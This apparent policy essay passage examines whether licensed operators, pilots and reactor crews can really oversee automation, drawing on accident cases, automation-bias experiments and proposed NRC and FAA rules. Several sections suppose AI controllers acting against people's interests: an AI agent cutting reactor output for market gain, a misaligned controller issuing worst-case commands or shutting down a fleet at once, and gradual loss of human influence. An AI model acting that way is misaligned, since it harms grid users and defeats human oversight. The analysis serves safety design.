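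Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight software dropped its protection against stalls. One pilot pulled the nose up and the wing stalled. All 228 people on board died. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough time and information to recover. But neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his sidestick. The stall warning also stopped when the wing's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

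The law helps direct blame toward the pilot, since section 91.3 holds the pilot in command responsible for the flight. Under certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take manual control, so if she then fails, the failure counts as hers alone.

The danger is that an organisation will punish the operator and keep the design. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a naval example. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost track of which station was steering. A display showed the right station, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy brought criminal charges against the captain, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system, though it later decided to replace the touchscreen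 controls with a physical wheel and throttles.

However, operators who are wrongly blamed may still have had real control. Elish studied how the public and the press assign fault, not how much power operators have, and the crew at Three Mile Island could have left the emergency pumps running. The blame also doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and a *New York Times* headline attributed them to a computer mistake. Elish suggests this was partly because months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer when the story broke. Official investigations can have the same effect in licensed industries. Those into Three Mile Island and the Colgan crash found fault with more than the crews.

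Still, the fear of blame can weaken control before any accident happens. Sterz and colleagues explain that people who must answer for an override may let a bad output stand.

### Approval for poor software

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, many concerned with courts, policing and welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the discretion of the person in charge, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies assume.

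Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that estimates a defendant's risk, but their decisions were usually worse, for instance when they detained people it had recommended for release. Explanations of the software's output do not reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust the software more even when it was wrong.

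Green's second criticism is that requiring oversight makes flawed software easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion. Green considers this circular. If the scores are not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they are allowed to, the court should have insisted that they be good enough. Austria's employment service used a similar defence. It praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

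Green does not discuss control rooms, but a vendor could use the same defence there. Kairós, for instance, says the pilot remains the decision-maker when using its cockpit software. That may be true, but it does not show that the pilot would catch the software's mistakes. If a regulator accepted such a statement as evidence of safety, software would have to meet a lower standard when a licensed operator was present, and a staffed control room could end up with worse software than an unstaffed one.

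Licensed operators do have advantages over the officials in Green's survey. They regularly take simulator tests of how they respond when equipment fails, which police officers and welfare staff normally do not. A wrong order to a reactor also usually shows on the instruments, while a wrongly denied benefit may never be discovered. The work differs too. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes people who take an active part in an AI system's operation from supervisors who intervene only when necessary. Green's evidence comes mostly from people who decide case by case, while reactor operators and pilots spend much of their time supervising.

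But these advantages have limits. Judges have more secure authority than any grid operator, but that did not make their overrides wiser. Green also cites research, including some on experts, which found that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

He would require a government agency, before adopting the software, to show by experiment that the people who will oversee it can do that job, publish the evidence and win public approval. The agency would then have to keep monitoring how the overseers used it. NuScale's simulator tests of its smaller crew were a similar exercise. PER-003-2 requires no such experiment from a grid company that installs AI.

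### How an office can outlast its influence

The first three arguments concern what happens when software makes mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its users asked. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because people direct them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and judgement.
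2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for that work. Organisations that insist on close human oversight lose ground to those that do not.
3. Employers and workers see this coming and stop investing in human skills, sometimes before the software is ready.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Elections and offices continue, but the officials rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.
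5. Organisations that profit from the change use their money to weaken the remaining rules.
6. Eventually people can no longer change the outcome, although no AI system has seized power.

If a grid company's control room has ten certified operators who can dispatch generators without AI, managers have to listen to them, because the company cannot supply power without them.

The company installs an AI dispatcher that works well, so it stops teaching manual dispatch. Two of the ten operators retire each year, and their certified replacements have worked only with the AI. After five years, none of the operators can dispatch without the AI. An operator who doubts a recommendation asks the AI whether NERC's standards would allow her to reject it, since its answers about the standards are more reliable than her own. Her managers used to need her agreement and now regard her objections as delays.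 There has been no accident to investigate, and the company has passed every PER-003-2 audit.

Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight, among other remedies, but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap. Companies gain more by evading a rule when complying with it costs them more money.

The second step depends on competition, which is weaker in licensed industries than in most of the economy. PJM has no rival running the same network, and the two-pilot rule binds every US airline. Another weakness is that the scenario assumes uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out of gradual scenarios in general, including this one. Accidents have interrupted the automation of licensed work before, when Congress or regulators tightened the rules after Three Mile Island, the 2003 blackout and the Colgan crash. At the imaginary grid company, though,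 a stricter rule in year six would come too late to keep the last people who knew how to dispatch by hand, and the company would have to train new ones from scratch.

### Regulating people and machines as one system

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, blame much of this trouble on the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person who is strong where an algorithm is weak and expect to get the best of both. But the combination has weaknesses of its own, such as poor handoffs of control between machine and person.

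They also complain that policymakers rarely decide what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors and keeping a system going when it breaks down. A "stand-in" role exists to show that somebody has done something about the risk, and a "warm body" role exists to preserve a job. One person can fill several roles at once. The second pilot, as the unions describe the job, catches errors, provides a backup and protects employment.

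Nuclear reactors, railways and medical devices are their three examples of successful regulation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required certain applicants for construction permits to design control rooms around "state-of-the-art human factor principles", which draw on research into how people perceive, decide and make mistakes. Its guidelines for reviewing these designs run to 563 pages and cover displays, alarms, workstations and automation. Railway rules are more prescriptive. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must guard against operators relying too much on the automation and give them timely information about what it has done and why.

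Crootof and colleagues conclude that "merely declaring 'there must be a human'" does not make a system succeed. In their view, regulators do best when they specify the person's purpose and then write rules on equipment, training and organisation to support it. They acknowledge that this is expensive and may not be worthwhile where failures do not threaten lives. Their account of reactors describes the rules but gives no accident rates, so it is better evidence that the method is sensible than that it works.

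By this test, the argument that licensed operators become a formality is weakest for reactors, where the licence is one part of a larger set of rules about people and equipment. It is strongest for the grid, where PER-003-2 itself does little more than require a human operator, though other NERC standards cover training and failed alarms.

### Signs of nominal control

Override rates are the most obvious thing to measure, but they are easy to misread. Operators should rarely need to override an accurate system, though Green reports that some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human isn't really deciding. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects exactly those 50 has an override rate of 0.5%, and so does one who rejects 50 at random and probably catches none of the errors.

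A better measure is the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch. Trainers can measure this by planting known errors in a simulator. Planting them in the real control room would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge warns, operators stop trusting a computer when someone artificially raises its failure rate.

Drills can show whether operators are able to work without the AI. A useful drill would start without warning and include a fault the crew had never practised. Companies could also compare operators who once did the work by hand with those who never did. If Bainbridge is right about inherited skill, the second group will fail more often, and the company will see the gap before the older operators retire.

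Operators should also be able to explain what the system is doing. A fluent explanation is weak evidence of understanding if the operator is repeating the AI's. Predictions are harder to fake, so an examiner could describe a situation and ask the operator what the system will do next and which faulty reading would make it do the wrong thing.

These tests could all miss the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because managers may ignore even a skilled operator. Evidence of that loss would have to come from the company's decisions, such as how often an operator's objection delayed a software update or changed a procedure. Reactor companies' annual operating tests already provide some of the evidence on skill. A PER-003-2 audit would give the same result whether or not the operators had effective control.

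## The case for safety that does not depend on the operator

Surprise drills and simulated errors can show a company whether its operators still have effective control. Many reactor designers would rather build a plant that stays safe even if the operators don't have it, because people make mistakes, get tired and occasionally mean harm, and no exam can rule that out. On this view, a machine that stays within safe limits whatever its operator does is better than a dangerous one that somebody watches.

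The argument grows stronger as the number of machines rises. Suppose each reactor has one event every ten years that a person must handle, and crews handle 99 out of 100 correctly. Across the 94 US reactors, that means one failure about every 11 years. With 1,000 small reactors and equally good crews, there would be one failure a year. Better training might raise the success rate to 99.5%, but that would only halve the failures. A design that needs nothing from the crew removes this source of failure, although its equipment can still break.

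### When the licensed person is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The first officer, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The Airbus A320 descended for about ten minutes while the captain tried to break in, then hit a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

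Nothing on the aircraft had malfunctioned. Envelope protection stops an A320 pilot from stalling the aircraft or rolling it over, but it allows a steady descent. A warning system sounded an alarm as the aircraft neared the ground, but it could not change the flight path.

Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings flight in 2015, had a valid licence and had passed his checks. French investigators found that several doctors had seen him in the months before the crash, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before it. None of them told the aviation authority. The investigators thought he hid his illness partly because he feared losing his right to fly and the income that came with it. Supporters of licensing rely on the same fear to keep operators careful.

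After the attacks of September 11, 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand an assault from the cabin, and a pilot inside could block the emergency entry code. The designers of this safety measure had assumed that the danger would come from outside the cockpit.

Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) allege that on 30 September 2026 the co-pilot of a flydubai Boeing 737 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. Pavithran (2026), in *flydubai incident probe*, reports their allegation that he meant to crash into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport and had taken two earlier flights there to learn the route. The aircraft lost around 17,000 feet in a minute, according to tracking data in Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026). The wounded captain managed to open the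 cockpit door, and a pilot travelling on board, a cabin crew member and several passengers restrained the co-pilot. A replacement crew landed safely at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

The co-pilot held a licence and a certificate of good conduct, and prosecutors say that checks on him revealed no warning signs. But unnamed sources in The New Indian Express's *UAE says co-pilot attacked captain on FlyDubai flight with cockpit's crash axe* (2026) said that Oman had barred him from flying because of concerns about extremist views, and that Oman Air had moved him to an administrative job. If they are right, somebody had spotted the danger, but a later employer still put him in the cockpit of a plane carrying 182 people.

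Licensing failed to screen out either man. But people stopped the flydubai attack, and having a spare pilot on board helped them land. An airliner that could prevent such a dive would need software with authority over both pilots. Some American F-16 fighters have a system that pulls up automatically when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but their pilots can override it. To stop a pilot who wanted to crash, designers would have to remove the override. A crew whose computers were acting on false readings, as on Qantas flight 72, would then have no way to override them.

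### Reactors that stop by themselves

Reactor designers can build a reactor that shuts itself down safely, an option aircraft designers lack because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight. On 3 April 1986, engineers at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho disabled the automatic shutdown system and cut power to the main coolant pumps while the reactor was running at full power. The coolant heated up and the core expanded, so more neutrons leaked out and the chain reaction died away. Later that day they blocked the removal of heat from the reactor's cooling system, with the same result. Neither test damaged the fuel, and no operator or computer had to stop the reactor.

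Just over three weeks later, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine also disabled protective systems for a test. Boiling in the cooling water sped up the chain reaction, and the control rods briefly added to it as they began to enter the core. The reactor exploded. This is not a controlled comparison, because the Idaho engineers had prepared far more carefully, but the physics of their reactor slowed the chain reaction instead of speeding it up.

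A reactor's size also matters, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A few hours after shutdown, the heat is about 1% of its full-power level. A large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power would still produce about 30 megawatts, enough to melt the core if cooling fails. A 10-megawatt microreactor would produce about 0.1 megawatts, which the surrounding structure and air may be able to carry away. The case for doing without operators is therefore strongest for the smallest reactors.

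### Five tests for a plant that needs no help

Part 53, in force since April 2026, gives this idea a legal category called the "self-reliant-mitigation facility". "Mitigation" means limiting the effects of something that has gone wrong. The NRC decides whether a plant qualifies when it approves the operating licence. Under eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the design must pass five tests:

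1. The plant meets the NRC's safety criteria without crediting a person with limiting the effects of any event. If a coolant pump stops at night, for example, the outcome must be acceptable even if nobody responds.
2. A systematic study of the plant's risks reaches the same conclusion. Such studies usually estimate how likely different chains of failures are, such as a pump stopping and a backup valve then sticking.
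3. The designers identify every function that safety requires and what will perform it. None of these functions may depend on a credited human action.
4. The plant's response relies only on features that a credible human error cannot disable and that nobody would have to work by hand if equipment failed. An operator who closes the wrong valve must not be able to stop the cooling.
5. The plant needs no important human action to provide defence in depth, meaning further layers of protection in case one fails.

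Most of the tests on this list concern whether the plant needs a person. The fourth also concerns whether a person could interfere, as the crew did at Three Mile Island when they cut back the emergency cooling.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan shows how hard it is to make safety independent of the operator. The plant's oldest reactor had an isolation condenser, which can cool a core for hours without pumps. It started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. Operators then switched it on and off by hand, following a procedure meant to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly. It was off when the tsunami cut the plant's power. The loss of power also triggered a signal to close the condenser's valves, and the operators could no longer tell whether it was working. The core melted. Engineers would call this kind of cooling passive, but operators had stopped it while following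 an ordinary procedure, and restarting it required people to open valves.

The fourth test refers to errors, which would not normally include sabotage. Separate security rules cover sabotage. A design that relies on the expansion of hot metal should also frustrate a saboteur in the control room, since no switch turns the expansion off. But Part 53 also accepts "engineered protections against human failures", such as a lock that prevents two valves from closing together, and an insider who knew the plant well might be able to defeat a lock.

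The tests rule out reliance on people but not on software, so a plant that depended on computer-controlled pumps could in principle pass if the computers and pumps met the NRC's other requirements. A reactor that cools by natural circulation and one that needs a working program could therefore both count as self-reliant. If the program were an AI system, the second reactor would depend on AI instead of operators.

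Specifically licensed operators run plants that fail any of the five tests. At plants that pass, GLROs take their place.

### When an outside signal sets the power

Load following shows how much difference the new rules make. Existing reactors may not change power on an automatic signal from outside. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* allows such signals at Part 53 plants if something can immediately refuse a demand that could endanger the plant or that its equipment cannot meet. Any one of these is enough:

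- an automatic protection system that acts earlier than the safety analysis requires
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

A Part 53 reactor that supplies a data centre could be running at 60% power at 2 a.m. when the data centre's software requests 90% within five minutes, a rise of 6 percentage points a minute. The reactor's control system, which has a limit of 3 points a minute, would reject the request. If the software then requested the same increase over ten minutes, the control system would accept it. The reactor's power would rise by half without any person approving the change or needing to know about it.

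Part 53 normally requires a licensed person to monitor the plant while somebody operates equipment that could affect the reactor's power, but not during load following. On the Sheridan and Verplank scale of automation, an existing plant must stay at level 5 or below for a load-following change in power, because a licensed operator must consent to it first. A Part 53 plant could operate at level 7 or above, where the person finds out afterwards, if at all. This is true even of Part 53 plants that rely on their operators in an accident, since the load-following rule covers them too.

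Supporters can reasonably reply that the operator's consent adds little here. A control system can check a demand against the fuel temperature many times a second, which a person cannot do. It is also unaffected by the boredom of a night shift.

But the control system has to reject only demands that are unsafe or that the equipment cannot meet. The rule does not distinguish between signals from people and signals from AI agents. At a Part 53 plant, an agent could therefore adjust the reactor's power to earn more in the electricity market. If the agent cut output on a cold night when a town needed the power, the control system could correctly classify the demand as safe and carry it out.

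### Microreactors with nobody on site

The proposed Part 57 goes further. NRC (2026) announced it in April as a faster way to approve fleets of identical microreactors, and expected it to save the agency and industry $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, mainly through fewer exemption requests and simpler reviews. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote and autonomous operation among the features applicants could include. The full proposal also covers sites with no staff, where a company using more highly enriched fuel would have to check its fuel stock at least every six months.

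Part 57 would classify plants by a simpler test than Part 53 does. It would define an "operator-independent facility" as one whose design demonstrates that no operator action is needed to keep radiation doses within a set limit. The definition includes no test of whether an operator's mistake could push the dose over the limit. The proposal addresses such mistakes separately, by requiring better control-room design at any location where a credible error could have that result. A plant could therefore count as operator-independent even though its operator could cause a serious accident, which Part 53's fourth test is meant to prevent.

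Generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) would run the plants whose safety does not depend on an operator. They would not apply individually or receive a licence document. The company would report their names to the NRC once a year and train them under a programme that the NRC inspects but does not approve in advance. The NRC would approve the company's method of examining GLROs, but would not give or mark the examinations. GLROs would not need a medical examination, because the NRC does not expect them to perform any safety function. The company would not need a full control-room simulator and could set its own rules on how much practice GLROs need, whereas Part 55 sets a minimum number of shifts for operators at existing plants. The NRC could still bar an individual from the work.

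GLROs would still have to be able to shut the reactor down by hand immediately. In an emergency they could also approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions, as senior operators can at existing plants. The NRC explains that it "cannot predict every possible scenario" a plant might face.

Pilots' defenders draw the same argument from Qantas flight 72, but the argument fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal. The NRC expects that some plants may go very long periods without anyone moving the controls by hand. A GLRO's one important decision would therefore come in an unforeseen situation, perhaps after years without practice. Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983, and Part 57 would bring it close to its most extreme form.

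The NRC interprets the Atomic Energy Act as requiring it to license anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls. Generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs) are therefore licensed more because of the statute than because of the plant's safety analysis. However, the Act does not require a person to manipulate the controls. If software did this entirely, the licensing requirement might not apply to anyone at the plant.

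The NRC's approval of staffing plans would be a stronger protection in that case. A company would have to support its plan with studies of the work people do, the plan would become part of its operating licence, and any later change would need a licence amendment. But the proposal sets no minimum number, so the protection would depend on what the NRC was willing to approve.

### Where the rules stand

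The presidential order behind Part 57 called for final rules by 23 November 2026, but the NRC was behind schedule in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a rule on the use of government test data as the first major change to reactor regulations the agency had completed under the order, so Part 57 was still a proposal then.

In July the NRC proposed a further package of just over 550 pages, which would also affect existing plants. NRC (2026) presented it as the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades, but listed no change to operator licensing. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) covers 17 key provisions, none of which concerns operators' licences or the size of control-room crews.

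One provision in the July package could still matter for AI. It would loosen section 50.59, which determines when a company needs permission to alter its plant, by letting companies use calculated risk figures to show that a change makes an accident no more than minimally more likely or more severe. That would help a company replace a familiar pump with a slightly different one, but it would help less with an AI controller, because the company would first have to know how often the controller fails and how.

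Much of the support for these changes rests on cost. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, has long argued that regulators should weigh the risks of new reactors against the harm done by the fossil fuels they could replace. By that reasoning, requiring an unnecessary operator is harmful as well as expensive if the added cost keeps a cleaner plant from being built.

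Licensed operators would be a large expense for a very small reactor. A microreactor that generates 5 megawatts of electricity without interruption and sells it at $100 per megawatt-hour would earn about $4.4 million a year. A single existing reactor needs four licensed people on every shift, and keeping four posts filled day and night takes about 20 people. If the microreactor needed the same staff and each person cost the company $200,000 a year, staffing would use up $4 million of the revenue, before the cost of fuel.

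In *Small Isn't Always Beautiful* (2013), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned the NRC not to weaken its requirements for control-room staff at small reactors. He argued that passive cooling might not work in accidents worse than the designers had assumed. The cost of staff does not answer that objection, because nobody should build a plant that is too small to pay for the people it needs to be safe.

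The dispute is therefore about whether the safety analysis is right. The Idaho tests are good evidence that a reactor can shut itself down after losing its cooling, but they involved one design under careful supervision. No plant licensed under Part 53 has yet operated, so there is no record of how often such plants behave differently from their safety analyses. An operator protects against a wrong analysis only if she would notice the error and know how to respond, and the company that got the analysis wrong would also have trained the GLRO.

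### Drones without certificated pilots

The FAA proposed a larger change for drones in August 2025. At present, a company that flies a small drone commercially normally needs a remote pilot with an FAA certificate, and somebody must keep the drone in sight. The proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's view. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects that the rule could transform emergency response, logistics and infrastructure inspection.

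The proposal would move responsibility from the certificated pilot to the company. The company would hold the FAA's permission to fly and appoint a supervisor responsible for its operations. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and give broad orders, such as telling one to return. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot certificate. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds.

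The safety of this arrangement depends partly on other people's equipment. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the pilot of a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in its planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the final rule since 10 July, and the FAA had not issued it by 3 December, four days before its legal deadline.

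The GLRO is a traditional role compared with Part 108's flight coordinator. A microreactor company would still have to name the licensed people at its controls, and the NRC could bar any of them. Under Part 108, a drone company could lose its permission to fly, but its flight coordinators would have no certificates to lose, so they would lack a pilot's best reason for refusing a manager's order. That may be acceptable for a drone delivering a parcel over farmland. It would be much harder to accept for aircraft with passengers, and Part 108 does not propose it for them.

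### Limits that also bind an AI

One clear advantage of good design over licensing, as a defence against misaligned AI, is that it doesn't depend on anybody noticing a problem. If an AI system in control of the Idaho reactor's pumps had turned them off, the expansion of metal in the reactor would have shut it down, even if the operator was asleep, out of practice or deceived by her screens. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that limits on AI can lie outside the AI system, because software cannot change how metal expands.

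Designers would have to show that these limits cover everything the AI could do. The two Idaho tests involved a loss of cooling, not a controller that kept pulling out the control rods. Part 53's fourth test concerns credible human errors, and an AI system might do things that no person would do by mistake. A better test for a plant with an AI controller would be whether the plant stays safe when the controller sends the worst commands its permissions allow, in the worst order.

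This approach suits nuclear power better than aviation or grid control. A small reactor can be designed to reach a safe state and stay there. An airliner has no such state until it lands, so a pilot or machine must keep making good decisions. On the grid, protective relays save a power line or generator by disconnecting it, but this may cause a blackout, which can kill people.

Even a reactor that can't release dangerous radiation can stop producing electricity. Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical 5-megawatt microreactors from one remote centre, with an AI system choosing their output. If the system shut them all down together, no reactor would be damaged, and every one would have passed its safety tests. But the grid would lose 5,000 megawatts at once, more than three times the demand that suddenly dropped off the grid in northern Virginia in 2024. Restarting the reactors would take people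 who could disconnect the AI and run the reactors without it. A plan that staffed each reactor according to its own radiation risk might not provide those people.

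## Can a licensed operator notice a fault in time?

Operators who can run a fleet of reactors without its AI are useful only if they notice in time to act that the AI has gone wrong. Supporters of licensing expect trained operators to notice, but Bainbridge expected them to struggle because automation leaves them so little to do. Psychologists have tested this on pilots for decades and more recently on doctors, and accident investigators have recorded what happened when crews faced real faults.

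### One failure in twelve years

If an aircraft's automation fails dangerously once in every 10,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will meet a failure about once every 12.5 years. If she checks the automation once a minute, she will make about 600,000 checks for every failure she finds, and each check that finds nothing gives her a little more reason to think the next one can wait.

Better automation makes her position worse because she gets less experience with real failures. Over a 30-year career she can expect two or three. If engineers make the automation ten times as reliable, and failures happen at random, nearly four in five pilots will retire without ever having one. But an airline with 10,000 such pilots, flying in pairs, would fly 4 million hours and still have 40 dangerous failures a year. Most would happen to crews who had never seen one outside a simulator.

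Simulators are the main remedy because an instructor can simulate a failure at any time. A captain who has a check or training session every six months will have about 25 in 12.5 years, and each can include several failures. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out that the armed forces have the same difficulty with tasks a soldier may never perform for real.

A simulator cannot easily reproduce the 12 quiet years, though. A pilot starting a simulator session knows that something is about to go wrong, so she gets more practice at responding to a failure than at noticing one near the end of a dull night flight.

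### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Noticing a fault takes attention as well as practice, and the reactor operators at Peach Bottom were not always attentive. The NRC ordered the plant shut down in 1987 after receiving a tip. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that over at least five months, operators, senior operators and shift supervisors had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. According to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, they had also played video games, read material unrelated to the job and at times left the control room area unattended.

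The NRC concluded that managers at every level knew or should have known that operators were sleeping on the job. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, it proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then the largest in its history, and fined 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. It had never before fined individual operators. Before the plant restarted in 1989, the company replaced many of its managers and stopped promoting people by seniority.

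No accident happened at Peach Bottom during those months, so nobody can say which faults a sleeping crew would have missed. But the case does show that a roster of licensed operators is not evidence that they are awake. Some of the shift supervisors, who were also licensed and were responsible for keeping the others alert, slept too, and the regulator learned of the problem because somebody reported it.

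### Missing what the aid misses

An alert operator can still miss a fault if she has an aid that normally finds faults for her. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without such an aid on a simulated flight. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to track a moving target, watched a map for points where they had to report their position, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

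Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. Students with the aid also followed nearly four of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each mistake by checking the map or gauges. Almost a quarter followed all six. The aid made a mistake about every five and a half minutes, so the students had far more reason to stay suspicious than a pilot who meets one failure in 12.5 years.

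Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. If a mistake did twice as much harm when the aid was wrong as when it was right, the students would have been safer without it. That could well be the case in a control room, since the events an aid gets wrong tend to be the unusual ones.

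Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor adding the word "verify" to each instruction made a measurable difference. Students who were taught about automation bias obeyed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the teaching did not reduce the number of events they missed.

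The result for pairs counts against the pilots' unions' argument that two pilots check each other's work. However, the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, and the pairs lacked the teamwork training that airline crews receive. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which two-pilot crews also showed automation bias, but that study had no single pilots for comparison.

Another experiment bears on whether the threat of losing a licence keeps people alert. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly a simulator and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more carefully. Losing a career is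 presumably a stronger threat than any an experimenter can impose, so the threat of losing a licence could still keep operators alert, but the study gives no direct evidence that it does.

### Which skills last

Some skills fade much faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

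*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a full simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was still good, although only two said they ever practised with the autopilot and its guidance display both off. With both off, the pilots strayed from an assigned speed on arrival in 15% of cases, compared with 8% under full automation, a difference that could be due to chance.

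The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight management system, a skill none of them practised. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

The researchers also tested whether pilots could spot a fault unaided. They secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures and then made instruments go wrong. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but five did not compare its reading with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 pilots followed the false figure until the stall warning came on. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

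Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they found it much harder to work out what it was before the aircraft was in trouble. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

Attention predicted performance better. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time under full automation and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. The pilots whose minds wandered most also set off the most stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. The pilots were a small group of volunteers. Their copilot had orders not to point out problems, so a normal crew might have done better.

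Pilots' manual flying skills also fade if they rarely use them. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, tested 57 pilots from a European airline, which scheduled the sessions as part of their normal duties so that the study would not attract only confident volunteers. In the early morning, on a simulated approach to Munich, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains and two of the 30 short-haul first officers went outside the limits that apply in a licensing test. The captains had more than four times as many flight hours, but had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

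The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, helps to separate these explanations. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots, both captains and first officers, from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted performance best, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

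The hand-flying results in the two studies look worse than Casner's partly because the standard was stricter. Casner and colleagues counted a departure from the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the European limit was one dot from the centre.

These findings suggest that American rules measure a pilot's experience poorly. The 1,500-hour rule counts total hours, which predict hand-flying less well than recent practice does. The recent-experience rule requires three landings in 90 days. The long-haul captains made 3.4 landings a month, about three times the required rate, and a quarter of them still missed the hand-flying standard.

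Pilots may not realise that their skills have declined. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate on all five.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

The crew of Air France flight 447 knew at once that something had failed, because the autopilot disconnected. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, puts the disconnection at 2:10:05 a.m. and the impact with the sea at 2:14:28, which left the crew 4 minutes and 23 seconds to work out what was happening.

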